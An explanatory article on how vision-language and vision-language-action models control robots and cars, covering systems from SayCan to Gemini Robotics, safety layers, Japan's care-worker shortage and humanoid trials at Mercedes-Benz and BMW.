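# Generative AI in robots and vehicles: elder care, industrial work and safety

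## How language models came to control robots and cars, and why ageing countries want them

Generative AI models, best known for running chatbots, are large neural networks that learn from examples to produce text, images or other data. Since about 2022, engineers have also connected them to robots and cars to produce movements, such as closing a gripper on a cup or changing lanes. Most of these systems use one of two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes in images or video and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot or car. Ageing countries, most of all Japan, are particularly interested in the technology because they expect to have too few people for care work and factory jobs.

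### From fixed programs to language models

A technician programs an older industrial robot by guiding its arm through a series of positions, which the controller stores and the arm repeats thousands of times a day. The program contains no representation of a car door or a weld, so if a door arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm repeats the same motion and misses it. Factories therefore clamp every part in the same spot and fence the arm off from people. Cameras later allowed some robots to correct their path as they moved, but those methods depended on visual features and geometric models that engineers built by hand, as Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* That is workable for welding but close to hopeless in a kitchen or a hospital ward, where people move things about all day.

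Language models contain a good deal of information about kitchens, but they produce only text, which cannot move a robot by itself. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, connected a language model to a robot by having the model help choose from a list of ready-made skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, drew up 551 short skills for a wheeled robot with one arm, gave each a label such as "pick up the sponge", and used the ones that worked best. For every skill, the system multiplies two probabilities. The language model estimates how likely the skill's label is as the next step for the instruction, and a separate network, trained by trial and error, estimates how likely the robot is to complete the skill from where it is. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, the system adds that skill's label to the text, and the scoring repeats until the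 label "done" scores highest. When a user mentions a spilled drink, a language model alone may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have, whereas SayCan chose to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it.

The researchers tried 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, human raters accepted 84% of the plans and 74% of the performances. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so performance fell much more than planning did. The system also had trouble with negation, such as a request for a snack other than an apple. The robot could perform only the actions on a closed list that engineers had prepared. This limited what it could do but helped with safety, because a person could read the whole plan in words and the robot could not make any unlisted movement.

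In *RT-2*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained existing vision-language models (VLMs) to write movements as they already wrote words, instead of choosing from a list. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and described each action with eight whole numbers: three for how far the hand shifts, three for how far it turns, one for how wide the gripper opens, and one for whether the task is over. In one demonstration, given the instruction "Bring me a drink", the model wrote a short plan to pick up a 7up can, then the string 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127, which software converted into motion.

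Across some 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor on familiar tasks and roughly twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It could carry a can to "the person with glasses", though no robot recording had included such a request, because it had learned the meaning from pictures and text on the web. Brohan and colleagues reported that the web data taught it no new motions, so its physical skills were limited to those in the robot recordings. RT-2 was also slow, and its largest version, which ran on remote computers, produced one to three actions a second.

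Both systems are now outdated, but the two ideas are still used, often together. Google DeepMind's later Gemini Robotics, for instance, uses one model to plan and another to move the robot.

### "Bring me the cup"

π0 is a convenient model for tracing a single instruction because Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) published the timing of each stage in *π0*. The company Physical Intelligence built the model from a VLM with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and a smaller network for movement.

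Two or three cameras each supply an image. An encoder turns each image into a row of vectors, or lists of numbers, with one vector for each patch of the image. The words "bring me the cup" become vectors of the same length. The VLM processes the images and words together, which links the word "cup" to the patches that show a cup. The robot's joint angles go instead to the smaller movement network, which also uses what the VLM has computed.

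A decoder then turns the result into movement. RT-2's decoder wrote tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, one after another. That takes time, and the time grows with the number of joints. π0 has a diffusion-type decoder, similar to the ones in image generators, which begins with random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion. In training, the researchers blend a recorded motion $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

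$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded motion). The network learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction that leads from the noise to the motion. In use there is no recording, so the decoder starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the direction $v$ that it predicts:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v$$

The model outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, enough to move the gripper some way towards the cup. On a consumer graphics card, the whole process takes 73 milliseconds: 14 for the images, 32 for the VLM and 27 for the ten steps.

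The cycle then repeats. On most of the robots, the motors receive 50 commands a second, but the model takes in new images only every half second, after the arm has carried out 25 of the 50 actions in its chunk. Between images, the arm moves without any correction from the cameras. If a resident reaches for the same cup just after the cameras have delivered their images, the arm may act on an outdated picture for half a second, during which a hand moving at one metre a second covers 50 centimetres. Something other than the model therefore has to be able to stop the arm. Cars work in much the same way, except that the model outputs a trajectory, the path with timing that the car is to follow over the next seconds.

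Some models have grown since then, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *ScaleVLA* that most VLAs still rest on small VLMs, some with only 2 billion parameters. They attached a movement decoder to a VLM with 552 billion. Running on four data-centre processors, it needed 216 milliseconds per chunk in simulation and 384 on a real robot. The larger model plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts, against four of ten for a 2-billion-parameter model, a clear difference but a very small sample. In simulation, it succeeded more than 96% of the time on two sets of table-top tasks. When the researchers altered the objects or the surroundings, its average fell to 45.1%, and no smaller model did better than 31.3%. The lower figure is more relevant to care homes, where objects and surroundings vary.

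General-purpose models can now also control a robot without a movement decoder. Yu and colleagues cite such experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but note that the repeated reasoning makes every decision slow and expensive.

### Where the training data come from

Language models learn from text that people have already put online, but no comparable store of movements exists. A photograph of someone holding a cup contains no joint angles or grip force. According to *HumanScale* (2026), collecting robot data therefore requires physical robots, human operators, planned tasks and controlled rooms. The main method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance by moving a special control rig or wearing a virtual-reality headset, while the system records everything the robot senses and does. Stulp and colleagues report that control rigs demand training and physical effort,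 and that headsets give the operator no sense of touch, which impairs fine work. Researchers therefore also record people directly, with handheld grippers, gloves or camera glasses. This is easier, but a human motion does not always fit a robot's reach, speed or strength.

Mixing the two sorts of data creates another difficulty, because training a whole VLA on movements can weaken its response to language. Stulp and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who finds the coach harder to understand after practising backhands. Designers now often keep this training from changing the VLM, or freeze the VLM altogether, as Yu and colleagues did.

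Robot training datasets are growing fast. RT-2 used data collected by 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of data, a little over a year of continuous recording. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) combined 14,618 hours of robot data with up to 45,938 hours of first-person video. Generalist AI reports 270,000 hours from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* says that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the training set for the company's next model, GEN-1, contains half a million hours.

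The company supports that announcement with curves showing that the error in predicting the next action falls steadily as data accumulate. But a low average error is weak evidence about rare events, such as a resident with dementia seizing the robot's arm, and these are the events in which people get hurt. Recordings of robots handling frail people will also remain hard to collect, because a failed attempt can injure someone.

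### Levels of automation and two meanings of "safe"

The engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation, three of which matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car drives itself within a permitted area and set conditions. Nobody inside needs to take over, because the car must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The levels describe who must respond to a failure, not how capable the software is, so the same VLA could be used in a Level 2 or a Level 4 car.

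Robots have no equally familiar scale, and people call them "safe" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean, such as handing a hot drink to a small child. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps dangerous failures of a machine's protective functions below a set rate. Engineers call a protective function safety-rated once they have shown that it meets a functional-safety standard.

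Robots need both functional and semantic safety, because improving one does not make up for lacking the other. Suppose a visiting four-year-old tells a robot "bring me the cup", and the cup holds scalding tea. The robot's arm has a safety-rated force limit, which cuts the motors whenever the arm presses too hard on anything. The robot hands over the tea gently, so the limit is not triggered, and the child burns herself even though every protective function works. This robot has functional safety but lacks semantic safety, since its force sensor cannot detect that the tea is hot or that the person is a child. Suppose a second robot's model reliably puts hot drinks out of a child's reach and alerts a carer, but its stop function is ordinary software on the same computer as the model. If that computer freezes while the arm is moving, the arm can run into the child. This robot lacks functional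 safety, and its model's good judgement cannot cut power to the motors when the computer has crashed.

Safety problems take a different form in robots than in chatbots. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a content filter cannot undo a movement that has already happened, that a check that takes too long may be useless even if its verdict is correct, and that one perception error can spread through a long series of actions. VLAs are also difficult for standards and laws to cover, because much of functional safety was developed for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance, which nobody does for a VLA.

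### Too few care workers

Japan's case for such machines rests first on the number of care workers it will need. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* (2024) estimates that the country's long-term care insurance system will need 2.40 million care workers in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, compared with about 2.15 million in the workforce in fiscal 2022. The "shortage" that officials and newspapers usually quote is 570,000, the difference between the 2022 workforce and the 2040 need.

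That figure is the number of workers Japan must add if it keeps those it had in 2022. But in fiscal 2023 the care workforce shrank for the first time since the insurance scheme began, by 29,000 to about 2.126 million, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. From that level, Japan would need about 594,000 more workers to meet the projected need for 2040. The projection is uncertain because prefectures derive it from the volume of services that municipalities plan to offer. The ministry's previous projection, in *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, put the 2040 need at 2.80 million, which is 80,000 higher.

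The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares long-term care workforces by the number of workers per 100 people aged 65 and over. Japan had 6.8 in 2021, according to Health Systems Facts, a website of country statistics. The same site puts people aged 65 and over at 28.9% of Japan's population that year and 37.7% in 2050, so Japan would need many more carers from a smaller working-age population just to keep the ratio constant.

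Factories will recruit from that pool too, which is one reason Japan's economy ministry supports "physical AI", its term for AI that acts through machines. Press reports disagree on the amount of funding. One gives 387.3 billion yen and another 6.3 billion dollars. These can't be the same sum, because they would be equal only at about 61 yen to the dollar, and the yen has never been that strong. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how much funding care robots will receive.

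Robots are one of several measures in care. The *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings* from Japan's Digital Agency, updated on 30 November 2026, lists higher wages and better conditions for foreign staff alongside using technology to lighten the workload. Homes that keep using care robots and digital tools after installing them can claim a supplement to their insurance payments. Most of these machines are far simpler than AIREC, a humanoid robot that turns a person in bed.

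## Gemini Robotics: one model plans and another moves the robot

Gemini Robotics is a family of robot models from Google DeepMind. It uses two models for the work that π0 does with one. A planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, watches the scene through cameras and decides what the robot should do next. A VLA then turns each step into movement. Google DeepMind released ER 2 in July 2026 with two VLAs: Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid, and the smaller On-Device 2, which runs on the robot and needs no internet connection. An improved VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. The company leaves the hardware to partners such as Apptronik, which makes the humanoid Apollo 2.

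"ER" stands for embodied reasoning, and an ER model is a VLM trained to understand physical scenes, plan a robot's steps and call other programs to carry them out. According to the planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), ER 2 takes in text, images, video and sound but puts out only text, so it cannot drive a motor itself. It calls tools by writing a request in a set form, and another program acts on the request. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that a tool can be a VLA, a robot's navigation software, Google Search or any function a developer has written.

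### One instruction, step by step

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an Apollo 2 robot given the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. This job is short enough for the VLA to do from that instruction alone. The planner is meant for jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, but the watering can is a simple example of how the two models would share the work.

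The planner receives the request and live video. It finds the can, the bin and the shelves in the video, puts the steps in order and sends the VLA a short instruction, such as "pick up the watering can". The VLA converts the camera images and the instruction into commands for the robot's joints, from the legs to the fingertips.

While the robot reaches for the can, the planner keeps monitoring the scene and works on the next step, which avoids a pause between steps. It also estimates how much of the current step is complete. Once it estimates that the can is in the robot's hand, it calls the VLA again to put the can in the bin. If the can has slipped, the planner can call the VLA to repeat the same step without restarting the whole job.

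The planner can work with other systems in place of a VLA. In a demonstration by Hansen and Xu, ER 2 had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, fetch a snack by calling the robot's own navigation and arm software. ER 2 can also divide a job between two robots.

As with SayCan, a person can read the plan. But ER 2 can write any instruction instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills, and a person cannot tell from "pick up the watering can" what path the arm will take.

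### How the planner knows that a step is finished

A retry depends on the planner detecting that something went wrong. Google DeepMind tests this ability by having the model watch a video and place each frame in one of five stages, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. ER 2 picks the right stage 57.4% of the time; guessing would score 20% if all the stages were equally common. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), written for the software firm eesel, copies the company's charts and lists 42.7% for the previous planner, ER 1.6, and 46.2% for the best rival in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. ER 2 still gets about four frames in ten wrong, though some of those errors may do little harm, because the score counts it as a mistake if a step is 65% done and the model judges it to be 55% done.

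When judging from video whether a task had succeeded, ER 2 was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 76.0% for ER 1.6. If the planner doesn't notice that the robot failed to pick up an object, it sends the robot to the shelf empty-handed. It can also mistake a completed step for a failure and have the robot repeat it, which is harmless when watering a plant but could give a person a second dose of medicine.

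Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of what retries are worth. Google DeepMind reports that Apollo 2 succeeds in 68.4% of attempts to pick something up from a table. If the planner notices 82.4% of the failures and orders one more attempt, the overall success rate becomes

$$0.684 + 0.316 \times 0.824 \times 0.684 \approx 0.86$$

If every failed attempt knocks the object to the floor, where the robot's success rate is 45.7%, the result is about 0.80. Both calculations assume that a second attempt is independent of the first, so a robot that repeats the same bad grasp will do worse than calculated.

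Google DeepMind's other timing test measures how well a model can identify when an event occurs in a video, such as the point when someone should stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3% for accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. At a pouring rate of 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would put almost 50 millilitres too much in the cup. The average could also hide a few large misses, since a model that was exact nine times in ten and about ten seconds off on the tenth would get much the same figure. Hansen and Xu present the result as evidence of the "sub-second latency" that robots need for safe operation, but latency is the time a model takes to answer, not the error in its answer. A robot that pours coffee has to cope with both.

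The company also tested the planner on whole tasks. According to Utomo's table, ER 2 succeeded 60.0% of the time when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 74.0% when a person teleoperated the robot, up from 48.6% and 63.6% for ER 1.6. With a person at the controls, about a quarter of attempts still failed. Most of those failures probably came from the planner, because people can recover from a clumsy grasp or work out what a vague instruction meant. The VLA's weaker execution lowered the success rate by another 14 percentage points.

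### From version 1.5 to version 2.5

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its first planner in March of that year, and it already worked with robot makers' existing low-level controllers. It could suggest a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path towards it when shown a coffee mug.

Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Before acting, its VLA wrote about the situation in a reasoning trace, which it used to break a long task into short segments. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that the VLA could transfer motions learned on one robot to another with a different body. The planner could look up information online. In an example from Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, a robot must sort rubbish into compost, recycling and trash, so the planner first finds the local recycling rules.

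These earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, mostly for work at a table. Version 2 added control of the legs, so a robot could walk, crouch and stretch, and of five-fingered hands with 22 separate movements. Google DeepMind published success rates for eleven tasks, all using the same trained model. Utomo lists them all, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* has matching figures.

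| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, whole body | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
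| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Insert a part precisely | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Assemble kits of tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Pick up and put down objects | 74.2% |

Success rates on the five-fingered tasks range from 32% to 92%, so the average of about 49% describes none of them well. Utomo explains the two light-bulb results by noting that unscrewing tolerates sloppy movement, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. All five rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If there were 25, the differences among the four harder tasks could easily be chance, but the gap between them and unscrewing could not. For care work, the floor result is perhaps the most discouraging,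 because fetching dropped things is one of the more straightforward ways a robot could help people who have trouble bending.

Adapting a model to a new robot now takes much less work. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, whereas RT-2's robot data took 17 months to collect. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because On-Device 2 has already learned from many other robots and the new examples only have to fit those skills to another body. Parada's figures also don't measure how reliably the robot works afterwards, and they apply to two-armed robots, not walking humanoids.

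Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the November VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The model continually adjusts a humanoid's centre of gravity so the robot can step, squat and bend while it works. In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, considered true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The company now advertises "human-level dexterity" on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. That would be a huge improvement in four months over a model that failed to screw in a light bulb almost two-thirds of the time, and a slogan is weak evidence for it.

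### General-purpose models as a rival design

Google DeepMind trained specialized models for planning and movement. Another approach is to have a general-purpose language model control a robot by writing code. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tried this in November 2026 with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a test of models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit for unfinished work,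 they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. On the other seven, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but only five dishes ended up in the rack across all the models' 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These results can't be compared directly with Google DeepMind's, which come from real robots and different tasks.

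Tests on real hardware support the same conclusion. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

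Such results weaken the argument that a robot needs a separate VLA because general-purpose models lack the skill to control it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team still found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly and did better when they supervised a trained controller. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November two language models led the company's robot-control index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Speed and cost are now better arguments for a separate VLA. Playground found that robots remain slow and that the most capable systems cost the most to run. A small VLA can keep correcting an arm's movement while a larger model is still computing a plan, which is important when the arm is close to someone's face.

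### The safety layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident.

The planner is the first safeguard. It can refuse to call a tool when the result would be dangerous, and it can ask a person for help when it is unsure. This layer, called semantic safety, might keep a cup of scalding tea away from a child. In one Google DeepMind example, the model analyzes a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and works out the last moment at which someone could intervene. The company tests refusals and requests for help with its own benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic.

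The planner can also influence how the robot moves by following physical constraints that a user sets and, as the coffee mug example showed, by proposing a safer grasp and path. Version 1.5 had separate low-level software for avoiding collisions with obstacles and people, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). This software needs an object's location but not its purpose.

If someone comes too close anyway, the planner can call a function that stops the robot. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. If the planner misses a person, the robot may fail to stop, or it may stop and then start again with somebody still beside it.

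The last safeguards are conventional ones, such as collision avoidance and limits on the force a robot may apply. They work even if the planner has misunderstood the scene entirely. Google said in 2025 that it would keep both alongside the new models, according to pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, which reposts a news report.

Google DeepMind reports large gains for the planner on two tests. The score for following safety instructions rose from 47.2% for ER 1.6 to 97.9% for ER 2. The score for detecting people within a metre rose from 51.1% to 93.0%, which still leaves seven errors in every hundred cases. Utomo points out that ER 1.6, a model made for robots and only a few months old, had done worse on both tests than general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests measure how well the planner reasons about constraints and notices people, not how often a robot completes a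 job without hurting anyone.

Google DeepMind wrote that human detection in version 1.5 was part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Parada correctly describes stopping for an approaching person as a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work alongside people, but a safety rating requires evidence about the whole chain from the sensor to the motors. In ER 2's case, a camera has to capture the person, the image usually has to travel to Google's computers, the model has to recognise the danger and write the request to stop, and the robot's software has to receive the request and act on it. If a connection is lost at any point, the request may never arrive.

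The chain is also slow. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. A person walking at a normal 1.4 metres a second can cross the one-metre zone between two images. A robot maker who wants a dependable stop therefore has to add one that works without the planner, such as a safety-rated scanner that cuts power to the motors when anyone enters the area.

In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the Gemini Robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare and transportation as examples. That rule very likely covers a robot that lifts or feeds frail residents, though it might not cover one that tidies an empty lounge. According to Utomo, Google also requires that identifiable people be told about the robot and give consent before they come near it, because the models use video and sound. Some care home residents with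 dementia will be unable to give that consent, and they may also be the most likely to walk up to the robot without warning.

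## Humanoid robots in car factories

Car factories are easier for humanoid robots than care homes because the floors are flat, the same parts arrive every day and the people nearby are trained adults. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Hyundai and Tesla all see humanoids as future factory workers, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Few of these projects have a published success rate. One that does is a trial with Mercedes-Benz, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 together with Gemini Robotics 2.5.

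### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Apptronik's Apollo 2 worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal parts from randomly filled bins and put them in trays in the order the cars coming down the line would need them (Abel, 2026, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The industry calls this kitting. Consecutive cars often need different parts, so a tray in the right order saves the assembly worker from searching for them.

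In tests at a Mercedes-Benz plant, a humanoid robot handled loose metal brackets, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Loose brackets are hard to pick up because they lie at different angles and can hook together. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the task's progress while a vision-language-action (VLA) model moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

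The trial took a lot of preparation. Apptronik runs a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots collect training data for its work with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot 'Robot Park'*). Google DeepMind also had its Gemini 4 Argon model generate thousands of simulated attempts in virtual copies of the workplaces, according to Abel. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (科创板日报, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). According to the same Chinese press report, the companies did not disclose the length of the task, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. The press reports don't define a failure or give the number of times a person helped, and they all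 describe the trial as a proof of concept.

The same model does much worse on some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model in that comparison scored 0%, 29% and 0%. Google DeepMind had reported 32% for a dustpan task in July, so the dustpan tests probably differ. The 96% applies to one task for which engineers had specially prepared the robot, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from an Apollo 2 newly assigned to another workstation.

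### What 96% means over a shift

Suppose that 96% is the success rate for each pick and that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. The chance of $n$ successful picks in a row is then

$$P(n) = 0.96^{n}$$

which gives 66% for ten picks and 44% for twenty. At one pick a minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 picks and about 19 failures.

The robot is far more reliable if the 96% refers to whole trays than if it refers to single brackets. The table compares the two readings, assuming ten brackets per tray.

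| What the 96% refers to | Success per pick | Ten picks in a row | Twenty picks in a row | Failures in 480 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pick | 96% | 66% | 44% | 19 |
| Each tray of ten | 99.6% | 96% | 92% | 2 |

The number of failures differs by a factor of ten between readings, so a factory manager would need to know which one is right before deciding anything.

Failures are also unlikely to be independent. If two brackets have hooked together, the robot may fail several times in a row until somebody separates them. This clustering would leave more than 66% of ten-pick runs perfect, but the expected total would still be 19 failures a shift.

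The missing number of attempts also matters, because a success rate based on fewer attempts is less certain. If 24 of 25 attempts succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the robot's true success rate would run from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

How much a failure disrupts production depends mainly on whether the robot detects it. If a bracket slips out of the hand and the robot picks it up again, the factory loses a few seconds. If the robot detects the failure but cannot recover, it has to call a worker. If each call took a worker two minutes, 19 failures would take up 38 minutes of the shift. The most disruptive failure is a wrong or missing bracket that the robot does not detect. An assembly worker then discovers the mistake when the car is already in front of them, and may have to stop the line. In the worst case,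 the worker fits the wrong bracket and somebody has to take the car apart later.

The planner's 82.4% score in Google DeepMind's test of judging success from video gives a rough idea of how often that might happen. If the planner judged both good and failed bracket picks with that accuracy, it would miss about three of the 19 failures and mistake about 81 of the 461 good picks for failures. After such a mistake, the robot might put a second bracket in the tray. Checking brackets in a fixed tray is probably easier than judging the varied tasks in that test, so the real error rate may well be lower. The calculation also assumes that the 96% counts only first attempts. If it includes successful retries, the remaining 4% are failures from which the robot did not recover.

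Abel adds that a human worker does this task with almost no errors. A robot that makes even two mistakes a shift, let alone 19, still needs someone to check its trays.

### Ten or eleven months at BMW

BMW has used humanoids for longer, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It first tested Figure 02, a robot from the Californian company Figure AI, for several weeks. In 2025 the robot began regular work in the body shop, where it inserted sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW Group says this work demands speed and accuracy.

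Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped produce more than 30,000 X3 cars. BMW Group gives the same number of cars but says the deployment lasted ten months.

These totals average 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, so one pick a minute is a realistic pace for the Mercedes-Benz calculation. "Contributed to" is accurate, but the robot loaded only three of the hundreds of sheet-metal parts in each car body.

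Ten-hour shifts every weekday for 11 months would come to roughly 2,400 hours, almost twice the reported running time. This may be partly because the robot did not work full shifts at first. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March of that year a Figure robot had operated only outside production hours, when it practised picking up and placing parts. It then moved to live production, still as a single robot doing the same limited task. In February, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had claimed that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. The later totals are more credible because they are specific, but they still come from Figure, which sells the robot.

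Figure's headline results leave out three numbers that a buyer would want: how fast a person does the same job, how often people had to intervene and how much each hour of work cost. Figure's newer robot, Figure 03, moves components from containers into trolleys and can pull the trolley along. Ulrich Wieland, BMW's logistics chief in Spartanburg, has since told the New York Times that it is "still slower than humans", as quoted by Carscoops. He added that development is moving quickly. His assessment carries some weight because BMW is a partner in the project and has little reason to understate the robot's speed.

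Figure 03's job at BMW resembles the one at Mercedes-Benz. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls it a "sequencing use case", which means putting parts in the order the line needs them, and presents it as much more complex than loading sheet metal. Sequencing suits the technology fairly well because the parts are small and someone can correct a badly filled tray before the parts reach a car. BMW is also expanding its tests to Leipzig, Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

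Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, also plans to have robots organise parts for its assembly workers, so there is no output yet to compare with BMW's.

### Do factory robots need legs?

Makers of humanoids argue mainly that factories already fit the human body. People reach into the bins, walk down the aisles and push the trolleys, so a robot of similar size and shape could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workstation. When a car maker stops producing a model, it has to reprogram or replace much of its fixed equipment, but a humanoid could walk to another part of the plant and learn a new task. Adcock says that the BMW deployment proved humanoids can be part of a "flexible, reliable manufacturing workforce".

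There is little evidence so far that humanoid robots are flexible. Figure 02 did one kind of task during its months in the body shop, and Figure introduced a new generation of robot for the next task. Apollo 2 needed weeks of extra training for the brackets. That may still be quicker than designing a conventional automated cell, but neither company has published a comparison.

Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He argues that simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less money. A fixed arm doesn't have to balance and can draw power from the wall. Camera-guided arms that pick loose parts out of bins were on sale long before the first vision-language-action (VLA) model, so it is fairer to compare Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz with one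 of those than with an arm that moves blindly between stored positions.

General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs, a design between the fixed arm and the humanoid. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, considers hands useful in a factory but says "it’s not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops. Wheels work well on a flat concrete floor, and a wheeled robot can pull a trolley too. Legs have a clearer advantage on stairs, over obstacles or in places too narrow for a wide, stable base.

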